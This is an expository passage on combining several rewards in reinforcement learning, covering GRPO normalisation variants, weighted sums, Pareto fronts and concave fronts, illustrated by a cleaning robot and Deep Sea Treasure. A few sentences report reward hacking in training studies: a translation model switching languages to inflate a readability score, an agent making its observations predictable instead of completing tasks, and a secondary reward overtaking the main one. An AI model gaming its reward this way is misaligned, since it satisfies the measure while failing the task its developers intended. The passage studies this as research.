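Developers of language models face these problems routinely, because they combine rewards such as correctness, brevity and formatting, each with its own scale. Many use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and the training program scores each answer and computes its advantage:

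advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them up and then normalise the total.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that summing rewards without rescaling them gives the most influence to the reward that varies most. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of about 5.1, so the correlations are about 0.2 and 0.98. The developer may have intended the two rewards to count equally, but the first has little influence on training.

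Researchers compared their method, MO-GRPO, with GRPO by training small models to translate English, with rewards for accuracy and readability. The readability reward varied more. With GRPO, a Llama model that was supposed to translate into Chinese produced text in other languages 68.7 per cent of the time, up from 14.7 per cent before training, because this raised its readability score. MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward within a group of outputs before adding the rewards together, reduced the figure to 5.6 per cent. An automated judge preferred the MO-GRPO translations to those of the untrained model 71.7 per cent of the time, compared with 33.2 per cent for the GRPO translations.

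Much of that gap came from a flaw in the readability score. When the researchers added a large penalty for output that wasn't Chinese, the figures rose to 74.0 per cent for MO-GRPO and 71.5 per cent for GRPO. They also tried measuring each reward's average and standard deviation once, on an older dataset, and using those fixed values throughout training. This worked almost as well as normalising within each group, which suggests that a reasonable scale matters more than constant updating. However, the measurements take an extra step and can be wrong for other kinds of text.

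### What is lost by summing first

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem with adding rewards before normalising. Suppose each group contains two answers to a prompt, and each answer earns 0 or 1 on each of two rewards. In one group the totals are 0 and 1, and in another they are 0 and 2. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's totals, so it gives both groups the same advantages, −0.71 and 0.71, even though the better answer in the second group satisfied both requirements and the better answer in the first satisfied only one.

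Their method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results, multiplied by any weights. The advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71 in the first group but become −1.41 and 1.41 in the second. A further normalisation across the whole training batch keeps the advantages from growing as developers add more rewards. Liu and colleagues, most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, compared the two methods on tool use, mathematics and programming. These are some of their results, with AIME standing for a school mathematics competition in the United States:

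| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Answers over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Answers over the length limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Codecontests, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Tests passed | 63.2% | 65.8% |
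| | Answers over the length limit | 14.2% | 14.3% |

Before training, the smaller DeepSeek model solved 29.8 per cent of the AIME problems but exceeded the length limit in 91.5 per cent of its answers. GDPO made the answers much shorter with almost no loss of accuracy, while GRPO lowered accuracy by more than six percentage points. The larger DeepSeek model did better with GDPO on three of the five mathematics benchmarks and slightly better with GRPO on the other two.

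These results do not show how much of the gain comes from the finer distinctions, because normalising each reward separately also changes the effective weights. In the tool-use task, correctness ranges from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1, so GDPO strengthens format relative to correctness. Both mathematics rewards are either 0 or 1, but their spreads can still differ. If half the answers are correct and 95 per cent are short enough, the standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.22, and separate normalisation more than doubles the relative influence of length. This may partly explain why GDPO's models kept to the length limit better.

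An independent comparison of GRPO and GDPO found a smaller difference. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained four sizes of a programming model on seven rewards and averaged the results across four benchmarks. GRPO and GDPO were within 0.2 percentage points for the three smaller models, and GDPO led by 1.6 points for the largest. The paper's own method did better than both at every size. It keeps the weights in the sum and changes only the divisor, so that a reward with a large scale cannot dominate the divisor. In the paper's worked example with three rewards, one accounts for 91 per cent of the variance GRPO uses to normalise.

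### What is lost by normalising first

Separate normalisation suits a developer who has no meaningful weights to begin with. For a developer who does, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, prove that it replaces the stated weights with different ones. If sᵢ is the spread of objective i within the group, the effective weight is

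effective wᵢ = (wᵢ/sᵢ) / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + … + wₘ/sₘ)

If each reward is divided by its spread before the sum, two equal weights with spreads of 1 and 4 become effective weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The effective weights also shift during training, because the spreads depend on the current policy. If all the spreads differ, the weights stay the same only when a single objective has all the weight. Normalising after the sum divides every objective by the same number, so it preserves the ratios between the weights.

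Rownak and colleagues tested this on a simulated hybrid truck with six costs, including fuel, battery ageing and exhaust gases. They had already put the costs on a common scale using fixed constants. When they also normalised each cost separately during training, the truck's behaviour varied little with the stated weights, and its battery finished some trips charged slightly above the permitted band. They trained this variant only once, but the result fits the proof. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) avoids this problem by dividing all parts of a robot's reward by the same number.

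Keeping the ratios within a group doesn't guarantee that a small weight has a small effect. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models on simulated household tasks, with a large reward for success and a small one for predicting what they would observe next. Early in training, every attempt in a group often failed. The success reward was then the same for all of them, and almost the only differences came from the small reward. If its weight is c, its value for one attempt is s, and the average and standard deviation of s within the group are s̄ and σ, the advantage is

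c·(s − s̄) / (c·σ) = (s − s̄) / σ

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the weight. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the prediction reward, and each time the model ended up succeeding at no more than 1 per cent of the tasks. It had learned to make its observations predictable instead. When Wang stopped dividing by the standard deviation, the model performed as well as it did without the prediction reward.

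Dropping the division helps only in some cases. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that it helped when rewards were noisy and close together, since dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the noise, and made little difference when answers were simply right or wrong. But when Liu and colleagues dropped it in the tool-use task, the model never learned the required format, probably because the format reward, with its smaller range, then had too little influence on training.

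Even when all rewards have the same scale, changing a weight can have little effect. In the mathematics task, Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5 to make the model concentrate on correct answers. These reductions changed the share of AIME answers over the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points with either method, and the share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. Keeping answers short was so much easier than solving the problems that the model learned it at almost any weight. To choose the right weight, a developer would have needed to know how hard each objective was for the model, which neither the range nor the standard deviation measures directly.

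Liu and colleagues got better results by giving the length reward only to correct answers, so the model could no longer earn it with short wrong ones. With GDPO, this change raised the larger DeepSeek model's AIME accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Lowering the weight on length now steadily increased the number of long answers, as expected.

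*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, also recommends making secondary rewards conditional on a correct answer if correctness is supposed to come first. The recommendation follows four attempts with variants of GDPO, none of which beat the existing method. According to the log, separate normalisation weakened the correctness signal in two of them. Another ran out of memory, so the runs are weak evidence against GDPO itself, but they do support making the secondary rewards conditional.

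## Which solution a given set of weights selects

Once the specifier has set the weights and units, the policy selected depends only on what the system can achieve. With two objectives, a drawing shows which policy that is and how far the weights could change before a different one is selected.

### Lines of equal score

Plot each of the robot's policies as a point, with the area it cleans on the vertical axis and its energy value, V₂, on the horizontal axis. The energy values are zero or negative, so A lies furthest to the left, at −2 kWh and 100 m², and D lies where the axes cross. Points further up or further to the right are better. Now take λ = 30 and draw every point with a score of 50, including points that no policy reaches. The score is area + 30·V₂, so these points satisfy

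area = 50 − 30·V₂

This is a straight line through B. It falls by 30 m² for every kilowatt-hour saved, because that trade leaves the score unchanged. Every other score has its own parallel line, and each line crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to its score.

The selected policy is the last one the line touches as it slides upwards without tilting. For λ = 30 that policy is B, because the lines through A, E, C and D cross the axis lower, at 40, 37.5, 28 and 0. A higher λ makes the lines steeper and moves the last point of contact to the right, towards policies that use less electricity. With three objectives the lines become parallel planes, but the procedure stays the same.

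A solution on the Pareto front is supported if it has the best score for at least one weight vector. A, B, C and D are supported, but E lies in a dent between B and C, so the sliding line touches another policy last whatever the weights are.

### The robot's four intervals

The selected policy changes at each λ where the last line touches two policies at once. A and B tie at λ = 20. B and C tie when 80 − λ = 40 − 0.4λ, so λ is about 66.7. C and D tie when 40 − 0.4λ = 0, so λ = 100.

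| λ (m² per kWh) | Policy selected | Area cleaned (m²) | Energy used (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | A | 100 | 2.0 |
| 20 to 66.7 | B | 80 | 1.0 |
| 66.7 to 100 | C | 40 | 0.4 |
| Above 100 | D (stays off) | 0 | 0 |

Each threshold is the extra area the robot cleans per extra kilowatt-hour when it switches to the next higher-energy policy. Policy A cleans 20 m² more than B and uses 1 kWh more, so anyone who would give up more than 20 m² to save a kilowatt-hour prefers B to A.

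The values of λ for which a policy is best form a single unbroken interval, because the gap between two policies' scores changes at a constant rate as λ rises. If B is ahead of a rival at λ = 25 and λ = 60, it is also ahead at λ = 40. Van Moffaert, Brys and Nowé, in *Efficient Weight Space Search in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, rely on the general version of this fact, that a policy that is best for two weight vectors is also best for all the weight vectors on the line between them.

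All weights within an interval select the same solution. Two engineers who choose 21 and 66 disagree by a factor of about three about the value of electricity, but both get B. The person who sets the weight can therefore make a large error without changing the result if the true rate is far from a threshold. For the same reason, someone who watches the robot run B learns only that λ lies between 20 and 66.7.

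At a threshold, a tiny change in λ has a large effect. Raising λ from 66 to 67 halves the cleaned area, from 80 m² to 40 m². This is harmless if λ is the householder's real exchange rate. At 66, B scores 14 and C scores 13.6, so the householder hardly minds which of them the robot runs. But if λ is an engineer's guess, the householder may mind very much, and the engineer cannot tell this from the close scores.

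When λ is above 100, the robot does nothing, because a policy scores more than zero only if it cleans more than λ square metres per kilowatt-hour, and the most efficient policy, C, cleans 100. More generally, a system that can stay idle without penalty will do so once the penalty weight exceeds the best return that any of its policies earns per unit of the penalised quantity. An engineer who doesn't know that figure can easily set the weight too high. Suppose the robot runs B at λ = 60 and the engineer doubles λ, hoping to halve the electricity bill. At λ = 120 the robot switches off instead of running C, which would have more than halved the bill.

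### Positive weights and zero weights

The idle robot is useless but Pareto-optimal, because no other policy uses as little electricity. If every weight is greater than zero, a weighted sum guarantees only that no available policy dominates the selected one.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose **V** has the highest score and some other value vector **V′** dominates it. Then V′ᵢ ≥ Vᵢ for every objective i, and V′ⱼ > Vⱼ for at least one objective j. The score of **V′** minus the score of **V** is

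w₁·(V′₁ − V₁) + w₂·(V′₂ − V₂) + … + wₘ·(V′ₘ − Vₘ)

No term is negative, and the term for objective j is positive, so **V′** has a higher score than **V**. This contradicts the assumption that **V** has the highest score. The argument does not depend on the shape of the front, and *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* applies it to arbitrary sets of options.

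With a zero weight the proof breaks down, because the only positive difference may be the one that the zero multiplies. Suppose the robot has another policy that also cleans 100 m² but takes detours and uses 3 kWh. At λ = 0, this policy and A both score 100, and the software may return either. The wasteful policy is only weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy beats it on every objective at once. (A beats it on energy but only equals it on area.)

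In theory, any positive λ breaks the tie in A's favour. But with λ = 0.001, the two scores differ by only 0.001, and a learning program's estimates are rarely that accurate. A specifier who cares only about area would do better with λ = 10, which still selects A but scores it 10 points above the wasteful policy.

### A smooth front

Many systems can adjust their behaviour gradually, so their Pareto front is a curve instead of a few separate points. If the curve is smooth and bulges outwards, the sliding line last touches it where their slopes are equal. If the slopes differed, the system could move a little way along the curve and gain more on one objective than it lost on the other, at the exchange rate set by the weights. The selected point is where the rate at which the system can trade the objectives equals the rate at which the specifier is willing to trade them.

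A quarter circle makes this easy to calculate. Suppose both objectives run from 0 to 1 and the front is the curve V₁² + V₂² = 1. With V₁ on the horizontal axis, the curve's slope at any point is −V₁/V₂, and the slope of a line of equal score is −w₁/w₂. They are equal when V₁/V₂ = w₁/w₂, and since the point must also lie on the circle,

V₁ = w₁ / √(w₁² + w₂²) and V₂ = w₂ / √(w₁² + w₂²)

Three weight vectors give these results:

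| Weights | w₁/w₂ | V₁ | V₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.67 and 0.33 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

Doubling the relative weight of the first objective raises its value by 26 per cent, and doubling it again adds only 8 per cent. The second objective loses 37 per cent with the first doubling and another 46 per cent with the second. The weight sets how much a small gain is worth, but the size of the gain depends on how the trade-off curve bends.

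Equal weights give a balanced result here only because the quarter circle is symmetrical. Suppose two people share a room. One is most comfortable at 18 degrees and the other at 22, and their discomfort grows with the square of the distance from those temperatures. *SURF* (2026), a paper on how weights map onto the front, gives a formula for problems of this kind:

best x = (w₁·q₁·b₁ + w₂·q₂·b₂) / (w₁·q₁ + w₂·q₂)

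Here b₁ and b₂ are the two ideal temperatures, and q₁ and q₂ describe how steeply each person's discomfort grows. If both grow equally steeply, equal weights give 20 degrees. If the second person's discomfort grows nine times as steeply, equal weights give 21.6 degrees. To get 20 degrees in that case, the person who sets the weights has to put a weight of 0.9 on the first person.

### Even steps in the weights, uneven steps along the front

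Evenly spaced weights, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, usually don't produce evenly spaced solutions, even on a front where weights can reach every part. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, trace this to the link between the weight and the slope of the front. The slope barely changes along a nearly straight part, so a narrow range of weights covers all of it. Where the front bends sharply, a wide range of weights leads to almost the same point. Someone who wants an evenly spread overview of the front therefore often needs very unevenly spaced weights.

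On the quarter circle the effect is mild. Five evenly spaced weights (w₂ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) select points at angles of about 0, 18, 45, 72 and 90 degrees. Evenly spaced points would require weights of 0, 0.29, 0.5, 0.71 and 1. *SURF* expresses the unevenness as a speed, the distance the selected point travels along the front per unit change in the weight. On the quarter circle this speed is twice as high at equal weights as at either end.

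Other fronts distort the spacing more. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* tried 99 evenly spaced weights on a smooth front for two costs and found that the selected points bunched near the ends. The steepness of that front ranges only from 8/3 at one end to 1/3 at the other. If the ratio of the weights is outside this range, no point between the ends matches it, so the optimiser selects an endpoint. By the curve's formula, 52 of the 99 weights select an endpoint.

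For the robot, weights that select B or C are even harder to find if the specifier measures energy in kilowatt-hours and makes the weights sum to one. B is then selected only if the weight on energy is between about 0.952 and 0.985, and C only if it is between 0.985 and 0.990. A sweep in steps of 0.1 finds A ten times and D once. In steps of 0.01, it finds A 96 times, B three times, and C and D once each. Dividing both objectives by their ranges helps a good deal, because 29 per cent of the weights then select B and about 10 per cent select C.

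With more objectives, even a very fine grid can miss solutions. Van Moffaert, Brys and Nowé changed the treasure values in the submarine problem Deep Sea Treasure so that weighted sums could reach all ten Pareto-optimal policies. With two objectives, time and treasure, random weights found an average of eight policies in 1,000 attempts. When a penalty for depth was added as a third objective, one policy was best for 95 per cent of all weight vectors, and a grid of about half a million combinations, in steps of 0.001, found only seven policies. A search that concentrated on the borders between policies found all ten, so the missing three were supported, but the regions of weights that select them were too small for the grid.

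Uneven spacing doesn't always make a set of solutions much worse. The 2026 study *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* compares ways of designing a beam that is fixed at one end, trading stiffness against material, with 20 designs per method. The weighted-sum designs were irregularly spaced. On a common measure of quality, the area of outcomes that a set of designs dominates, they scored 0.463 against 0.468 for the best method, a difference of about 1 per cent. But a set can score well overall and still have a gap in the part of the front that the user cares about. Botros, Wilde and colleagues, who work on robot planning, object that evenly spaced weights give no error bounds, so the specifier can't tell how much better a solution between two of the tested weights might be.

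### Choosing weights before seeing the front

The selected solution depends on the weights, the scale of each objective and the shape of the attainable set. The person who sets the weights can usually find out the scales, but often doesn't know the shape until the system has been optimised. *SURFACE* (Jiang, Sattigeri and Chen, 2026) describes the map from weights to solutions as nonlinear and unknown in advance, and estimates it from solutions that the optimiser has already found.

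This makes weights a poor way to specify a particular result, and sometimes no weight will produce it. If the robot gets the new motor, which cuts A's consumption to 1.2 kWh, A has the highest weighted sum up to λ = 75, and C has the highest from there to 100. B still cleans 80 m² for 1 kWh, but no value of λ selects it any more.

None of this matters if the person setting the weights knows the user's exchange rate between rewards, but *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* notes that precise weights are rarely known beforehand and can be hard to justify.

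The geometry also applies only if the optimiser finds the highest score, and in practice it may stop elsewhere. The beam study attributes part of the irregular spacing to local fronts, sets of designs that no small change improves, which divert the optimiser. In language-model training, *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) examines cases where a secondary reward takes over from the main one. Changing the weights affected when the takeover began but not where training ended. A specifier who gets an unexpected result may therefore have chosen the wrong weights, or may have chosen the right ones but not trained the model to the policy they select.

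### Flat stretches

On a straight part of the front, the slope is the same everywhere, so one weight vector gives all its points the same score. Suppose the robot's battery lasts for 60 m², which it can divide between the kitchen and the hall. The front is then a straight line from (60, 0) to (0, 60). With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, every division scores 30. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, cleaning only the kitchen scores 30.6 and cleaning 30 m² of each scores 30, so the robot doesn't clean the hall at all.

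An even division is supported, because it ties for the top score at equal weights, but no weight vector makes it the only top scorer. At equal weights, the software may return 30 m² of each room or 60 m² of kitchen, depending on an arbitrary detail such as which option it tried first. A householder whose exchange rate is constant values all the divisions equally, so any of them will do. A householder who wants both rooms reasonably clean would care which one the software returned, but a weighted sum doesn't represent that preference.

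Flat stretches also appear when a system alternates between policies. If the robot runs A on half the days and B on the others, it averages 90 m² and 1.5 kWh, which is halfway between A and B on the plot. At λ = 20, this mixture ties with A and B at a score of 60. At any other λ, either A or B scores higher than the mixture, so a householder who wants 90 m² for 1.5 kWh can't reliably get it by adjusting λ.

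*Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* proves that with two objectives, different value vectors tie for the highest weighted sum at at most countably many ratios of the weights (20, 66.7 and 100 for the robot's five policies). With more objectives, a weight vector drawn at random has zero probability of producing such a tie. Policies with the same value vector can also tie, for example if they clean the same rooms in a different order, but then the user loses nothing whichever one the software picks.

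This rarity is a problem for a specifier who wants a point in the middle of a flat stretch. A sweep of the weights shows only the two ends unless it includes the one exceptional ratio, and at that ratio all the points score the same, so there is no reason to prefer any of them. The same paper shows that a different formula can remove the tie. When both objectives run from 0 to 1 along a straight front, one can square each objective's shortfall from its best value, multiply it by that objective's weight and minimise the sum. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 then select the point (0.7, 0.3), whereas the ordinary weighted sum would select (1, 0).

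## Solutions that no weights select: concave parts of the Pareto front

A compromise policy on a flat stretch of the Pareto front ties for the highest weighted sum at one exact ratio of the weights. Policy E cleans 60 m² with 0.75 kWh and suits the householder with the allergic child, but no choice of weights gives it the highest weighted sum, even in a tie, because it lies in a concave part of the front between B and C.

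### Why E never wins

E scores 60 − 0.75λ and B scores 80 − λ, so E beats B when

60 − 0.75λ > 80 − λ, which means λ > 80

C scores 40 − 0.4λ, so E beats C when

60 − 0.75λ > 40 − 0.4λ, which means λ < 57.1

No number is both above 80 and below 57.1, so at least one of B and C is always ahead of E:

| λ | Score of B | Score of E | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 30 | 24 |
| 57.1 | 22.9 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
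| 66.7 | 13.3 | 10 | 13.3 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 100 | −20 | −15 | 0 |

E comes closest to being selected at λ = 66.7, where it is 3.3 m² behind the best solution. The front is only slightly concave at E, but even a slight concavity means that no weights select it.

The same thing happens to any solution that lies below the straight line between two others. The point halfway between B and C on the plot has 60 m² and 0.7 kWh. Its score is exactly the average of the scores of B and C:

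60 − 0.7λ = ½·(80 − λ) + ½·(40 − 0.4λ)

E cleans the same area as this halfway point but uses 0.05 kWh more, so for any positive λ it scores less than the average. An average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one, so either B or C must score more than E. In general, let **V** be a solution and let **V′** and **V″** be two others. If a point on the line between **V′** and **V″**, a share t of the way from **V″** to **V′**, dominates **V**, then for all positive weights

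u(**V**) < t·u(**V′**) + (1 − t)·u(**V″**) ≤ the larger of u(**V′**) and u(**V″**)

Changing a reward's units or dividing it by its range doesn't let any weights select E. Either step stretches the plot along one axis, which keeps straight lines straight and leaves E below the line from B to C.

With three objectives, there may be no weights that select a solution, even if no point on a line between two others dominates it. Suppose a robot has three policies that each clean a different room completely, and a fourth that cleans 30 per cent of all three rooms. Mixing two of the one-room policies leaves the third room dirty, but mixing all three equally cleans a third of each room. If the weights sum to one, the fourth policy scores 0.3. The largest weight is at least a third, so the policy that cleans the room with that weight always scores more.

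### When weights can reach every solution

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves that if the attainable value vectors form a convex set, every Pareto-optimal policy has the highest weighted sum for at least one weight vector.

With two objectives, a plot can show the proof. If P is a Pareto-optimal point, no policy reaches the region of points that are better than P on both objectives, because it would dominate P. This region and the attainable set are both convex and don't overlap, so by the hyperplane separation theorem a straight line separates them. The line passes through P, which lies on the edge of both. If the line's slope sets the exchange rate, no attainable point scores more than P, because every attainable point lies on the line or on its worse side. The line can't slope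 upwards, because it would then cut through the region of better points, so neither weight is negative.

One of the weights may have to be zero. On the quarter circle from the previous section, the point (1, 0) has the highest score only if the second objective's weight is zero. Grand-Clément shows that positive weights are enough to select any Pareto-optimal point if the attainable set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners.

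The robot's five policies don't form a convex set, because the line from B to C contains no policy except at its ends. So the theorem doesn't apply to them unless the robot may also choose among them at random.

### How random choice removes the dent

Suppose the robot chooses between B and C each morning by tossing a fair coin. On average it cleans 60 m² and uses 0.7 kWh, which beats E. Any random mixture that runs B on between 50 and 58 per cent of days beats E. At the upper end, the robot cleans an average of 63.3 m² with the same electricity as E. So if the robot may choose at random and only averages count, E is no longer on the Pareto front.

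A system can also randomise within a run, choosing its action with fixed probabilities each time it is in a given situation. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the value vectors of such policies form a convex set if there are finitely many situations and actions and later rewards are discounted. In principle, weights can therefore reach every Pareto-optimal stochastic policy. For more than a decade before this proof, researchers had believed that the set was irregular and had dents.

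This result is less obvious than the one for the coin toss, because averaging two policies' action probabilities doesn't usually average their value vectors. Lu and colleagues show that changing the probabilities in a single situation moves the value vector along a straight line, though not in proportion to the change. They then combine changes in several situations to reach any point between two given value vectors.

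A shorter proof, which both they and Grand-Clément describe, starts from how often a policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying these frequencies by the rewards and adding up gives the policy's value vector. Averaging the frequencies of two policies gives the frequencies of a third policy, whose value vector is halfway between the other two. The averaged frequencies also determine the third policy's action probabilities. For example, if the averaged frequency is ten for being at the bedroom door and four for entering from there, the third policy enters with probability 0.4.

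The proof requires all objectives to share one environment. Sometimes each objective is instead the same robot's result in a different possible house, where the same action can have different consequences. Grand-Clément shows that the robot may then need to remember its past to reach parts of the front. Even with two environments and equal weights, finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

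With a shared environment, the attainable set is a polytope. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that its corners are deterministic policies and that, except in rare numerical coincidences, neighbouring corners act differently in only one situation. With two objectives, straight lines join neighbouring corners on the front. The robot's front then runs in three straight pieces from D to C, C to B and B to A, and E lies below the piece from C to B.

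### Weak control on the straight pieces

In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied weighted sums in tasks with a fixed number of steps. Positive weights find all the Pareto-optimal policies if stochastic policies are allowed, but can miss some if policies must be deterministic.

Even for stochastic policies, Qiu and colleagues object that the specifier has little control over which solution comes out, because the straight pieces of the front are flat stretches. (The paper's list of contributions attributes this weakness to deterministic policies, but the analysis concerns stochastic ones.)

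The robot's coin toss, for example, scores the same as B and C at λ = 66⅔ and lower than one of them at any other λ. A specifier who enters 66.6 gets B every day, and one who enters 66.7 gets C.

Lu and colleagues give this as one of two reasons why learning programs miss much of the front in practice. The other is that most programs favour deterministic policies. To address both, Lu and colleagues add a bonus for randomness to every reward. The bonus bends the straight pieces of the front outwards, so each weight vector has a single best solution, and a small change in the weights moves that solution only a little.

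A simplified version for the robot shows the effect. Let p be the probability of running B on a given day, and otherwise let the robot run C. The score with the bonus is

p·(80 − λ) + (1 − p)·(40 − 0.4λ) + α·H(p)

H(p) is the entropy, a measure of randomness that is zero if the robot always runs the same policy and highest when p is 50 per cent. The number α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 2, the best p is 88 per cent at λ = 60, 62 per cent at λ = 65 and 27 per cent at λ = 70. Without the bonus, the best p would be 100, 100 and 0 per cent.

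The bonus makes control smoother, but it also makes the robot run C on 12 per cent of days for a householder whose exchange rate really is 60 and who would like B every day. A larger α makes the solution less sensitive to errors in λ but also moves it further from what the user wants. Lu and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tested their method on simulated walking robots. The method outperformed earlier weight-based methods on all four robots, but on the one where they varied the bonus, the largest bonus lowered the final results.

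A specifier who already has both B and C can avoid the bonus and toss the coin outside the learning program. To choose the odds, they need to know what each policy achieves.

### When dents still matter

Some users can't accept a random policy, and if the policy has to be deterministic, the concave parts of the front remain. Grand-Clément gives the example of medical treatment, where the policy chooses a treatment based on the patient's condition. A random policy would leave part of that choice to a random number generator, which is hard to explain to practitioners.

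The concave parts also remain if the result of each single run matters, which is the case that expected scalarised return describes. Tossing a coin between B and C cleans 60 m² on average but only 40 m² on half the days, and on those days the allergic child breathes the dust.

Training may also find only some of the policies. The convexity theorem covers all stochastic policies, but a learning program may return only a few. If the specifier has to pick one of the robot's five policies, the attainable set is five points again, and no weights select E.

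Whether E lies in a dent depends on which other policies training has found. Without C, E would lie on the line from B to D, and all three would tie at λ = 80. Finding C benefits most users, but it means that no λ selects E.

A householder with a constant exchange rate doesn't need E, because whatever their rate, some other policy is worth at least 3.3 m² more to them. A householder who accepts random choice and cares only about averages doesn't need E either, even if their exchange rate varies, because the mixture of B and C cleans as much with less electricity. E can therefore matter only to users whose rate varies and for whom the mixture is no substitute, such as the family that needs 60 m² cleaned every day.

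### Deep Sea Treasure

Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, argued that scalarisation, such as a weighted sum of rewards, has "fundamental limitations" as a way to find Pareto-optimal policies. They wanted learning systems to produce a set of solutions along the front, and they presented three test problems with known fronts. Lu and colleagues cite this paper as one source of the belief they correct, that weighted sums miss some of these solutions. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because weights do miss solutions if policies must be deterministic, and Lu and colleagues' theorem is about stochastic policies.

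The usual test problem for concave parts of the Pareto front is Deep Sea Treasure. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) traces it to a collection of benchmarks that Vamplew and others published in 2011. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a 10-by-11 grid and can move up, down, left or right. Each step subtracts one point from the time objective. The dive ends when the submarine reaches one of ten treasures, and the more distant treasures are worth more. Moves are deterministic, and the shortest route to each treasure is Pareto-optimal among deterministic policies.

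In the original version, the nearest treasure is one step away and worth 1, and the farthest is 19 steps away and worth 124. The treasure 17 steps away is worth 74, but it would have to be worth about 110 to lie on the straight line between these two. The other seven treasures also lie below the line, so a weighted sum selects only the nearest or the farthest treasure. The choice switches when the weights make one step count as much as 6.8 points of treasure.

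Mossalam and other researchers changed the treasure values in 2016 to make the convex version, and other papers have used their own values. The test library MO-Gymnasium offers both versions. According to its *Deep-Sea-Treasure* page, the default is a convex map whose largest treasure is worth 23.7. The library's *Available environments* page lists the concave version separately, with the earlier treasure values. Testing a weight-based method only on the default version won't show how it handles concave parts of the front.

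The concave version is a problem for weighted sums only if the submarine can't choose at random or if the user cares about the result of each dive, not just the average. If the submarine picks between the nearest and farthest treasures with a fair coin, it averages 62.5 points and 10 steps per dive. That is better on both objectives than the treasure worth 24, which is 13 steps away. But each dive brings back either 1 point or 124.

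### What weights found in the experiments

In 2013, Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé published an early comparison on the concave version in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They tried weights across the whole range and measured the area of outcomes that the solutions dominate, counting only outcomes that take fewer than 25 steps. The weighted sum scored 762. The two end treasures alone give exactly this figure, because the farthest contributes 124 × 6 = 744 and the nearest adds 1 × 18 = 18. The Chebyshev method, which judges a solution by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, scored 938.

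In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) ran a similar comparison with standard software. They trained each of the first two methods below with 11 weight vectors, spaced 0.1 apart, for 400,000 steps each. The third, Pareto Q-learning, uses no weights and tracks several trade-offs at once. They repeated everything ten times.

| Method | Solutions at the end, out of 10 | Area dominated |
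|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |

The weighted sum kept only the nearest and farthest treasures. Shah and Jeewa discounted both rewards by 10 per cent per step, which gives these two solutions the value vectors (1, −1) and (18.61, −8.64). These values imply that seven of the 11 weight vectors favour the farthest treasure and four the nearest, so nine of the 11 training runs added no new solution.

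As with the beam designs, the gaps barely change the area measure. The weighted sum missed eight of the ten solutions but scored only 3 per cent less than the full front, because the two end solutions already dominate most of the area.

Shah and Jeewa also noticed that the weighted sum found other treasures during training and then lost them. They suspect that the scalarisation favours certain regions of the front. The shape of the front alone explains the weighted sum's losses. Whatever the weights, every treasure in the dent scores less than one of the ends, so a program that keeps improving its score must eventually leave the dent. This doesn't explain why the Chebyshev method, which can reach dents in theory, lost solutions too. Its small lead over the weighted sum is also hard to reconcile with its large lead in the 2013 experiment.

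The ranking reversed in a second test, Four-Room, where the system collects three kinds of shapes and nobody knows the true front. With 64 weight vectors per method, the weighted sum found more solutions than the Chebyshev method and dominated a larger volume, 71.4 against 49. Pareto Q-learning could not handle the number of situations. So a method that can reach concave parts isn't the better choice for every Pareto front.

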